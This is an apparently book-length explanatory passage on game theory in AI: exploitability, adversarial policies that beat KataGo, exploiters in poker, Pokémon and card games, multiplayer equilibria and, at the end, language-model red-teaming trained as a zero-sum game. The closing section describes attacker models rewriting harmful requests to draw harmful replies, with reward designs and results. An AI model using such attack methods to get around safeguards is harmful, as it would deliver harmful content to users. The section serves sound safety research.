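| Nearly perfect equilibrium policy from CFR+ | 0.72 | exploitability is at least 0.72 |
| Opponent trained to beat this agent | 2.23 | exploitability is at least 2.23 |
| Exact best response | 2.39 | exploitability is 2.39 |

The match against the CFR+ policy did not reveal 70% of the trained agent's weakness. Uniformly random play has an exploitability of 2.37, so by this measure the agent was no better than random.

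Write $u(\sigma,\pi)$ for what an opponent $\sigma$ wins on average from the agent $\pi$, over both seats. Then

$$u(\sigma,\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\sigma'}u(\sigma',\pi)=\mathrm{expl}(\pi)$$

Any opponent's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, and a better opponent gives a higher bound. If an opponent wins nothing, that shows only that exploitability is at least zero, which is true of every agent. An upper bound must hold against every possible opponent, so it requires an exact best response or a proof like the one for CFR. Nobody has either for the strongest agents in Go, Stratego or full no-limit hold'em.

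### Learning a best response

Beating an agent with a frozen policy is a one-player problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning can handle it when the game is too large for an exact best response. The exploiter that Timbers and colleagues built works as follows:

1. At each decision, sample hands the agent might hold, according to how likely each one is given the agent's policy and its actions so far.
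2. Search ahead from these samples. Take the agent's replies from its own policy, and use a neural network to estimate the value of lines that the search doesn't finish.
3. Play a move that the search favors.
4. After the game, train the network to predict the search's choices and the final result.

The exploiter never sees the agent's real cards, because a best response can't depend on them. But it must be able to query the agent's policy and list every hand the agent could hold, which rules out games like Stratego.

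With neural networks, these exploiters found between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability in Leduc hold'em and liar's dice. The results in Texas hold'em varied more. Against a player who acts at random, the exploiter found 99% of the available winnings, while local best response, the poker-specific test described earlier, found 65%. Against a player who always calls, which is about as simple as a policy can be, the exploiter found only 69%, while local best response found 99%.

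In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter that beat an early version of an agent, saved after 50,000 training steps, but failed against versions saved after 100,000 steps or more. They think the exploiter never won a game against these later versions at the start, and so had nothing to learn from. But even at its best, the agent was not especially strong, and couldn't beat the standard chess program Stockfish above level 5 of its adjustable strength. Stockfish, which is free, could therefore beat the agent at higher levels, even though the exploiter's training hadn't found a way to beat it.

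In Go, the exploiter beat a strong agent no matter how much the agent searched, although more search made the exploit take longer to find. The exploit relied on most Go software counting dead stones that human players would remove before scoring. The agent passed in positions where counting these stones made it lose.

As in Schmid's chess example, exploitability can't distinguish a strong Go program that has one losing line of play from a hopeless program. The amount of work needed to find such a line is more informative, so later Go studies compare the computing used to attack a program with the computing used to train it.

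### A poor player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions so that it would win some games.

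The first adversary got KataGo to pass too soon and lose on a technicality of the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

They repeated the attack on the patched version and got a very different adversary. This one leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The new adversary also worked against the unpatched program:

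| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

When it searches 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

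The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis. Yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. The matches that tested the Stratego and Generals.io agents in the previous section involved far less scrutiny.

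Go has no hidden information, so optimal play doesn't require bluffing or randomizing. KataGo lost because its network misjudged positions with large rings of stones, and its search didn't correct the mistake in time. Idealized forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, but KataGo only approximates them. Its network learned mostly from positions in its own games, and no theorem limits its errors in positions those games rarely reach.

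### Three defences

A short explanation can teach a beginner to avoid the ring trap, so it seemed likely that a superhuman program could learn to avoid it too. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new adversaries against each defended program.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already put the first defence in place by starting a small share of training games from positions with rings. The share was 0.08% from December 2022 and later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning, but a retrained version won 65% of games against the December 2023 network when it searched 4,096 positions per move. At 65,536 positions, the adversary still won 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. Wu then added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, but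 the next adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. It gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where the rule against repeating a board position stops KataGo from recapturing. KataGo trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

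The second defence was to train the program repeatedly against new adversaries. Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary to beat the current program, then trained the program with 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The final program rarely lost to any adversary it had trained against. But a ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, won 90% of games, and still won 42% when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. They then trained another adversary, starting from an early version that didn't yet use rings and without access to the program's intermediate versions. It also learned a ring attack.

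| Defence | New attack | Attacker's wins | Attack's computing as a share of the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | retrained ring attack | 92% | 8% |
| Training on ring positions | two-stone gift | 91% | 6% |
| Nine-round arms race | ninth adversary | 90% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | ring attack from an early starting point | 81% | under 5% |

Both defences failed mainly because the program learned to handle particular attacks but not the general idea behind them. The ring attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences and find all the versions equally easy to defend against, but the program had to learn to handle each new version separately.

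The third defence replaced the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighborhoods and combines the results. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe, which would fail on large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on one. With heavy search, the program played at the level of top human players. A retrained adversary still won 78% of games when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. Even the original adversary, which was never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, because training against an opponent with the same blind spots does little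 to make a program explore them.

The defences did make attacks harder. The last attack in the table won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computing. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate many different attacks with less computing, and for training methods that generalize from fewer attacks. They also mention PSRO, but it did poorly in most of the mid-sized games, so it is hard to be optimistic about it without a test in Go.

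### Later Go networks

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They played 720 games against the original ring adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the mixed network in 23.9% of games and a purely convolutional network in 70.4%. The mixed network seems to judge rings better. But the adversary had never trained against it, and KataGo's first defence also did well on this kind of test before a retrained adversary beat it.

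In August 2026 the KataGo project switched its self-play to transformers, and a transformer is now its highest-rated network. The ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, and the project warns that this may inflate them slightly. A weakness shared by all of these networks wouldn't show up in the ratings. Wu discusses circular groups as one of the remaining difficulties in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview. Testing whether the new networks resist ring attacks would require training a new adversary.

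### Exploiters in games with hidden information

In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained agents for the two-player battles used in official Pokémon tournaments, where both players choose their moves at the same time and some facts about each team stay hidden. Their best agent won all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some games against an expert who had qualified for the World Championships. They then trained an exploiter against this agent and three others that had learned to play with more teams. After 3 million training steps, the exploiter won about 100% of games against each of the four. These win rates are for the pairing of teams that suits the exploiter best, which makes the test severe, but a real opponent could also look for favorable pairings.

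The exploiter started from a network that imitated human players, because an exploiter starting from scratch might never win and so never learn, as happened in chess. In the expert's experience, strong human players could adapt and beat the agent after enough games in a row, which also hinted at the result.

Ratings had not indicated this. The highest-rated of the eleven agents that Angliss and colleagues compared in the single-team setting lost 83 of 100 games to the agent rated third. That agent lost 62 of 100 to a lower-rated one, which lost 83 of 100 to the highest-rated agent. A single rating per agent can't represent a cycle like this.

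The training method may be partly responsible. The best agent was trained with a form of fictitious play, where the convergence guarantee covers only the average policy. Angliss and colleagues used only the latest policy.

Two agents can also be about equal in a match and do very differently against an exploiter. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (September 2026) compared ByteRL, the champion program for the card game Legends of Code and Magic, with a new agent that searches during play. ByteRL picks its moves directly from a network. The new agent samples possible hands and decks for the opponent and looks for the turn that works best on average across them. The study trained an exploiter against ByteRL and against two versions of the new agent, using the same procedure each time:

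| Agent | Wins against ByteRL | Exploiter's wins after training |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | about 50% | 90.1% |
| Search, first version | 50.5% | 61.9% |
| Search, second version | 56.6% | 69.3% |

The first version was almost exactly even with ByteRL, but the exploiter won 28 percentage points less often against it than against ByteRL. The second version did better than the first against ByteRL and worse against the exploiter. However, the matches and the attacks used different settings. In the attacks, for example, the searching agent knew the opponent's deck list, and the first version sampled only 16 possible worlds instead of 64. Comparisons within the matches or within the attacks are therefore reliable, but comparisons between the two are only suggestive.

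A better attack might still win more than 61.9%. Search may have made the agent harder to learn against without removing its weaknesses. It had a similar effect in Go, where it made attacks harder but didn't prevent them. The study also didn't test attacks on the agent's tournament version, which samples up to 384 worlds.

### What a near-perfect opponent misses

Many poker developers have no exploiter to test their agents against, but they can test them against a very strong program. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) made this easier with a public service that lets any agent play two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI. In 2022 this near-equilibrium program beat Slumbot, the last winner of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100) over 150,000 hands. By comparison, strong professionals typically win about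 5 bb/100.

Both players start every hand with 200 big blinds. The service uses a method called AIVAT to subtract the estimated effects of luck, which gives the same precision with a tenth of the hands. In the March 2026 study, each language model played 5,000 hands. The models received the history of the hand as text and had no calculators or other tools. The table gives some of the results, with standard deviations:

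| Player | Result (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Always folds when possible | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| Always checks or calls | −241.1 ± 26.2 |

GPT-4 lost far more than a player who folds whenever possible. The best model released within the next three years lost about an eighth as much, and newer models may well lose even less. Some of the remaining losses came from simple misreadings. GPT-5.3 mistook the suits of its own cards in about 2% of hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as matching.

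A model could break even in this benchmark and still be easy to exploit. Provost and colleagues distinguish between choosing actions that lose money against a perfect opponent and choosing actions that belong in an equilibrium policy, but with the wrong frequencies. A fixed equilibrium opponent reveals only the first kind of mistake.

To see why, let $v$ be the value of the player's seat and $\sigma^*$ the equilibrium opponent. The amount that a policy $\pi$ loses relative to $v$ is

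$$v-u(\pi,\sigma^*)=\sum_I P(I)\sum_a\pi(a\mid I)\,\big[v^*(I)-q^*(I,a)\big]$$

Here $P(I)$ is the probability of reaching information set $I$, $q^*(I,a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ against this opponent if the player makes no later mistakes, and $v^*(I)$ is the highest such payoff at $I$. The bracket is zero for every action that an equilibrium policy uses at $I$, so the player can mix those actions in any proportions, or always pick the same one, without changing the total.

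In one Kuhn poker equilibrium, player 1 always checks at first, then calls a bet with the king, folds the jack, and calls with the queen one time in three. Like the player 2 who never bluffs, a player 1 who always folds the queen instead does no worse against equilibrium play, still losing the usual 1/18 of a chip per hand. But a player 2 who noticed this habit would bluff with every jack and win 1/6 per hand, three times as much. If player 1 always calls with the queen, player 2 can stop bluffing and again win 1/6.

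The language models appear to have many such habits. In the big blind, GPT-5.3 reraised an opening raise only with the very best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed this could fold to the reraise unless they also had a very strong hand. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it never takes advantage of such patterns. Provost and colleagues expect the models to be highly exploitable because they mix their actions too little and seem to choose the best play for each hand separately, without considering what the choice reveals about the hand.

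GPT-5.3's loss of 16 bb/100 is thus an estimate of a lower bound on its exploitability, which may be much higher. GTO Wizard AI won only about a twentieth as much from Slumbot as local best response had won from the 2016 version, and differences between the versions are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Provost and colleagues hope to add opponent modelling to the benchmark so that it also penalizes agents for taking actions with the wrong frequencies.

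## What is lost with more than two players or partly shared interests?

The guarantees described so far are for two players with exactly opposed interests. Outside that case, a player can follow an equilibrium policy and still do badly, because the policy no longer guarantees a useful minimum payoff. Equilibria also become much harder to compute. Many contests outside card games involve more than two players or partly shared interests. The developer of a language model, for example, wants to stop attackers but also to help honest users.

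### Two equilibria that don't fit together

Two boats fish the same lake. Each season, each captain decides on a small or a large catch without knowing the other's choice. If both take a large catch, the fish stock collapses and neither earns anything. Captain 1's payoff comes first:

| | Captain 2: small | Captain 2: large |
|---|---|---|
| Captain 1: small | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Captain 1: large | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

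This game has three equilibria. In the first, captain 1 takes a large catch and captain 2 a small one, and in the second they do the reverse. In the third, each captain takes a large catch one time in three and earns 14/3, or about 4.67, on average.

If captain 1 follows the first equilibrium and captain 2 follows the second, both take a large catch and earn 0, the worst result in the table. This could not happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other.

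Always taking a large catch guarantees captain 1 only 0. The randomized policy guarantees 4/3, which is what it earns if the other captain always takes a large catch. Always taking a small catch guarantees 2, so it is the maximin policy. A linear program can still find this policy by assuming the other captain only wants to reduce captain 1's payoff. But if both captains take a small catch, each earns 6 and could earn 7 by switching alone to a large catch, so their maximin policies are not an equilibrium.

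With three players, the same problem arises even if the payoffs sum to zero. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. Everyone showing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone showing tails. If players 1 and 2 follow the heads equilibrium and player 3 follows the tails equilibrium, player 3 loses 2 every round.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates the equilibrium selection problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, where each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. The players are evenly spaced in every equilibrium, but there are infinitely many such equilibria. If each player chooses one separately, they will probably end up unevenly spaced.

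### Why equilibria are hard to find

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his theorem doesn't provide an efficient way to find one. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and then Chen, Deng and Teng, showed that finding one is PPAD-complete, even with two players.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a combinatorial principle guarantees that a solution exists (Goldberg, 2011, *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*). The standard PPAD problem can be pictured as an enormous network of one-way roads, where each town has at most one road in and one road out. A route that starts from a town with a road out but none in must end somewhere, and the problem is to find such an end. A short program can look up any town's neighbors, but following the route to its end could take exponentially many steps.

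"Complete" means that the problem is in the class and is as hard as anything in it. A fast method for finding equilibria in all two-player games would therefore solve every other PPAD problem, including finding certain market equilibria and fair divisions. Nobody has found such a method. A proof that none exists would also settle the P versus NP question, which *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, December 2026) calls the biggest open problem in mathematics.

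PPAD-completeness is about the worst case, so particular games, such as the fishing game, can still be easy to solve. In November 2026, *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (2026) extended the PPAD-completeness result to a stricter kind of equilibrium. With three players, exact equilibria can require irrational probabilities, and finding one is complete for another class, FIXP, as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) notes.

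Settling for an approximate equilibrium helps less than one might hope. The error of an approximate equilibrium is the most that any player can gain by deviating, with all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For two-player games, the lowest error that any known polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee was 0.3393 for fifteen years, and then 1/3. In October 2026, Li and Li's *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* lowered it to about 0.3095 with an algorithm developed using OpenAI's Codex. Even the collapse of the stock in the fishing game meets this standard, because each captain could have gained only 2 by taking a small catch, which scales to 2/7, or about 0.286.

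Algorithms can achieve smaller errors in quasi-polynomial time, which means roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps for a game with $n$ actions per player. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proved that for some fixed error no algorithm can do much better, assuming a version of the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI refuted the original hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT, in October 2026. According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the refutation does not directly contradict the PPAD version, which already allows for savings in running time of the size found.

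Deng and colleagues also prove a stronger result under the PPAD version. For any error below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that error. Guaranteeing an error of 1 is trivial, since no player can gain more than that.

### What low regret still delivers

Regret minimization works with any number of players and any payoffs. If player $i$'s average regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\varepsilon$, then for every fixed policy $\pi_i'$

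$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(\pi_i^t,\pi_{-i}^t)\;\ge\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}^t)-\varepsilon$$

If a mediator picks one of the $T$ rounds at random and asks everyone to play that round's policies, the inequality means that no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by refusing in advance and playing one fixed policy instead. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, this random choice of joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, so low regret for everyone leads towards one.

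The joint record of play approaches this equilibrium, but each player's separate average can be worse. Suppose the captains take turns, one taking the large catch in odd seasons and the other in even seasons. Each earns 4.5 on average. Against the same moves, a captain would have earned 3.5 by always taking a large catch and 4 by always taking a small one, so neither has any regret. Each captain's average policy, however, is to take a large catch half the time. If they both follow that policy independently, the stock collapses in a quarter of seasons, they earn 3.75 each on average, and either could gain by always taking a small catch.

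In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, players also have no reason to deviate after hearing their own recommendation. Suppose a fisheries office picks one of three results with equal probability: both boats take a small catch, only boat 1 takes a large one, or only boat 2 does. It tells each captain only their own part. If a captain is told to take a small catch, the other is equally likely to take a small or a large one, so the captain expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from disobeying. A captain told to take a large catch knows the other will take a small one, and earns 7 by obeying instead of 6. On average each captain earns 5, which is more than in the randomized equilibrium.

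Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker requirement than correlated equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a mediator who always gives both players the same random throw creates a coarse correlated equilibrium. The players always tie if they follow the mediator, and a player who instead commits to one throw in advance also averages zero. But a player who hears "rock" before deciding knows the opponent heard it too, and can win by switching to paper.

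Games with several moves allow versions in between. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, players get each recommendation only when they reach the decision, and get no more after they disobey one. Farina and Pipis (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games*, describe how learners approach each kind of equilibrium by comparing their play with a larger set of alternatives:

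| Alternatives the learner won't regret missing | Equilibrium approached | Exact polynomial-time algorithm for game trees |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed policy throughout | coarse correlated | yes |
| Switching to a fixed plan after a particular recommendation | extensive-form correlated | yes |
| Any linear change to the realization plan | linear-deviation correlated | yes |
| Any change to the policy | correlated | unknown in 2024 |

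*Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (Farina and Pipis, 2024) gives the algorithm in the third row. Every linear-deviation correlated equilibrium also satisfies the two weaker definitions, so this algorithm finds equilibria of all three kinds. For a full correlated equilibrium, exact polynomial-time algorithms exist when the game is a table of payoffs. In game trees, two 2023 results give polynomial time for any fixed error, but the time may grow exponentially as the error shrinks. "Polynomial" here refers to the size of the tree, and the tree for full no-limit hold'em is too large for these algorithms to be practical.

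These equilibria guarantee only that a player can't gain by deviating if everyone else obeys. A captain who obeys an instruction to take a large catch still earns 0 if the other captain ignores the office.

A learner can still guarantee itself low regret against any opponents. Regret compares the learner with fixed policies, including the maximin policy, so in the long run the learner's average payoff can't stay below the maximin value, which is 2 in the fishing game. This guarantee covers a learner that keeps adapting, not a frozen copy, and the maximin value can be far below the learner's equilibrium payoff. The comparison also takes the opponents' moves as given, although they might have reacted differently to another policy.

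A learner is harder to manipulate if it keeps stronger kinds of regret low. Farina and Pipis cite a result about a learner facing a strategic opponent in a two-player game with private information. The learner must have low linear-swap regret to stop the opponent from earning more than it could by announcing a policy and letting the learner respond.

Learning is unlikely to reach a Nash equilibrium in general. *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) conjectures that if an efficient learning rule always reached one, even if only in games without special coincidences in their payoffs, every PPAD problem would be easy to solve.

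### Pluribus

In 2019, Brown and Sandholm used CFR for six-player no-limit hold'em, although its convergence proof doesn't cover more than two players. Their program, Pluribus, first computed a blueprint strategy by playing against copies of itself with a sampled version of CFR. This took eight days on a 64-core server and used less than 512 gigabytes of memory. Renting the server would have cost about $144.

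Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint in the first betting round and searches after that. DeepStack estimates values from every player's hand probabilities, which takes more computation with each extra player. Pluribus instead assumes that, where its search stops, each remaining player can choose among four ways to continue: the blueprint and three versions of it, biased towards folding, calling or raising. An unbalanced policy would do badly against one of these, so the search tends to avoid it. The search also assumes that everyone has followed the previously computed policies so far, much like unsafe subgame solving. During play, Pluribus needed only two processors and less than 128 gigabytes of memory.

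Brown and Sandholm tested it in two formats, using AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck:

| Players | Hands | Pluribus's win rate (mbb/g) | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| One professional, five copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |

In the first format, 13 professionals took turns over 12 days and shared $50,000 based on their results. They played under fixed aliases, so they could track each opponent's habits but didn't know who else was taking part. In the second format, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands. Elias lost 40 mbb/g and Ferguson lost 25, but Ferguson's loss was not statistically significant on its own. The two-sided 95% interval for Pluribus's win rate in the first format is about −1 to 97 mbb/g, so the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

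CFR worked partly because some of its properties hold in every finite game. Each player's regret per round still shrinks, and CFR learns to avoid actions that are always worse than an alternative, then actions that become bad once nobody uses the first group.

The structure of poker probably also helped Pluribus succeed. Most players usually fold early, and once only two remain, one player's further gain is exactly the other's loss. The rules also forbid collusion and give players few ways to cooperate. If these features are the main explanation, Pluribus's success is weak evidence that its methods would work in games that depend on alliances or negotiation.

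Brown and Sandholm conclude more broadly that carefully designed self-play and search can produce superhuman play in large multiplayer games even without strong theoretical guarantees. They also argue that the goal in six-player poker should be to beat strong humans consistently rather than to reach a particular kind of equilibrium.

A more skeptical reading is that the professionals didn't have enough time to find Pluribus's weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm take its fairly steady win rate as a sign that it had none the humans could exploit. But these players had only 10,000 hands and a changing lineup, while Libratus's opponents had 120,000 hands and studied them together. Brown and Sandholm also note that people learned to beat the leading Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs with experience. The attacks on KataGo make this reading harder still to dismiss.

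The format with five humans tests equilibrium selection better than the format with five copies of Pluribus, whose policies developed together. With five humans, a single copy plays against policies it never trained against. Its profit in that format suggests that equilibrium selection matters much less in poker than in the Lemonade Stand Game.

### Opponents who work together

Neither format tested collusion. The copies of Pluribus could not collude, because they didn't adapt and didn't know who they were playing.

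The heads-or-tails game shows how much collusion can matter. If players 1 and 2 secretly flip a coin before each round and both show the result, player 3 is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 per round on average, whatever player 3 does.

Without a shared coin, the pair is much weaker. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads, chosen independently. If player 3 knows these probabilities and shows tails, the average payoff is

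$$p+q-4pq\;\ge\;(p+q)(1-p-q)$$

This is never negative when $p+q\le1$, and when $p+q>1$ showing heads works equally well. So if the pair commits first, player 3 can always earn at least 0. If player 3 commits first, the pair can hold them to −1 by both showing the side that player 3 shows less often. The two sides of the minimax theorem are no longer equal, even though the pair's interests are exactly opposed to player 3's.

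The product $pq$ also rules out linear programming, as such products did for the player who forgot their card. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that finding even a fairly accurate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete when two teams of two play each other. With a team on only one side, the problem is complete for CLS, a class within PPAD whose hardest problems also have no known fast algorithm. Finding the best equilibrium for a team against one opponent is NP-hard.

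Teammates may also agree on a plan in advance but be unable to share their cards during play, as in bridge. Together they act like one player who forgets some cards whenever the turn passes between them, so the difficulties of imperfect recall return.

If teammates share everything throughout the game, they count as a single player. The minimax theorem then applies again, but the combined player has far more private information. Two colluding hold'em players can have 1,624,350 combinations of hands, 1,225 times as many as one player. Five players colluding against a sixth can have about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ combinations, too many for a solver that tracks every possible holding, as DeepStack does.

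## What happens when language-model red-teaming is trained as a game?

Red-teaming can be set up as a two-player game between language models. An attacker writes a prompt, a defender replies, and a scoring model rates the exchange. If the attacker's payoff is always the negative of the defender's, the game is zero-sum and the minimax theorem applies. Researchers have trained models on such games since 2023. The trained defenders give fewer harmful replies, but nobody has measured how close any of them is to an equilibrium.

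### The players and what they see

Each round starts from a seed, a plain request that is either harmful or benign. The attacker rewrites it without changing its intent. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and replies. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful reply or refuses a benign request. Without the benign requests, the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

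The defender sees the attacker's whole prompt before replying, but does not see the seed. If the score depends on the seed, the best reply to an ambiguous prompt depends on how often the attacker writes that prompt from harmful seeds, just as the decision to call a bet in poker depends on how often the opponent bluffs.

Red Teaming Game, a 2023 paper by Ma, Yang and colleagues, presented an early solver for this kind of game. The solver builds a population of attackers for multi-turn conversations. Like PSRO's collection of policies, the population keeps older attacks in play, so a defender can't do well by resisting only the newest one. Most of the systems below train one current attacker against one current defender, which risks the cycling seen in other self-play.

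### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, present Self-RedTeam, which they first released in June 2025. A single model plays both roles under different instructions. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program draws seeds from a set of 26,000, half harmful and half benign. Half of each kind go straight to the defender, and the attacker rewrites the rest.
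2. The defender replies to every prompt. Both roles reason privately before answering.
3. A classifier, WildGuard, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely in each role, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting version.

The defender gains points for a harmless reply and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains or loses points for deciding correctly or incorrectly whether to refuse. The attacker gets the negative of both amounts. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use the same two terms in a later system, with weights of 1 and 0.5. Those weights give the defender these scores:

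| Request | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Benign | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Self-RedTeam has two more reward terms that are not zero-sum, since earning them does not lower the other player's reward. Each player earns points for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer, and the attacker earns points for preserving the seed's intent. Liu and colleagues interpret these terms as penalties for breaking the rules of an underlying zero-sum game. The game with penalties matches the underlying game exactly only in the limit of infinitely large penalties.

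They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and compared self-play with training the defender on fixed prompts. In some runs, the model also trained on its own answers to benign requests, to preserve its conversational ability. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B as percentages. WildJailbreak and HarmBench are collections of test prompts, and the last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model.

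| Training | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmful replies, HarmBench | Benign look-alikes answered | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 74.2 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Fixed prompts | 51.4 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Fixed prompts, with practice | 50.5 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with practice | 37.2 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

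The last version halved the rate of harmful replies with little loss of helpfulness. It also refused 98.5% of the plainly harmful requests in another test, up from 89.3%. But self-play generated 50% more training examples than the fixed-prompt runs had, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an adapting attacker. The advantage was also smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model. When both methods included practice, that model's rate of harmful replies on HarmBench was 16.1% after self-play and 15.9% after training on fixed prompts.

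Self-play had a clearer effect on the variety of attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. Game theory predicts this difference, since only an opponent that adapts can punish predictable play.

### Why an equilibrium defender would be safe

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game gives a safe reply to every possible prompt. They assume that harmful replies score −1, safe replies score at least 0, and refusing is always safe.

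Write $u(\pi_A,\pi_D)$ for the defender's average score. At an equilibrium $(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)$, neither player gains by deviating alone, so for all other policies

$$u(\pi_A^*,\pi_D)\;\le\;u(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\;\le\;u(\pi_A,\pi_D^*)$$

On the left, let the defender refuse everything, which scores at least 0. On the right, let the attacker always send one particular prompt $x$. Then

$$0\;\le\;u(\pi_A^*,\text{refuse})\;\le\;u(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\;\le\;u(x,\pi_D^*)$$

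The defender's average score is therefore at least 0 on every prompt, including prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends. This is the same kind of lower bound as in poker, but here the comparison is with refusing everything.

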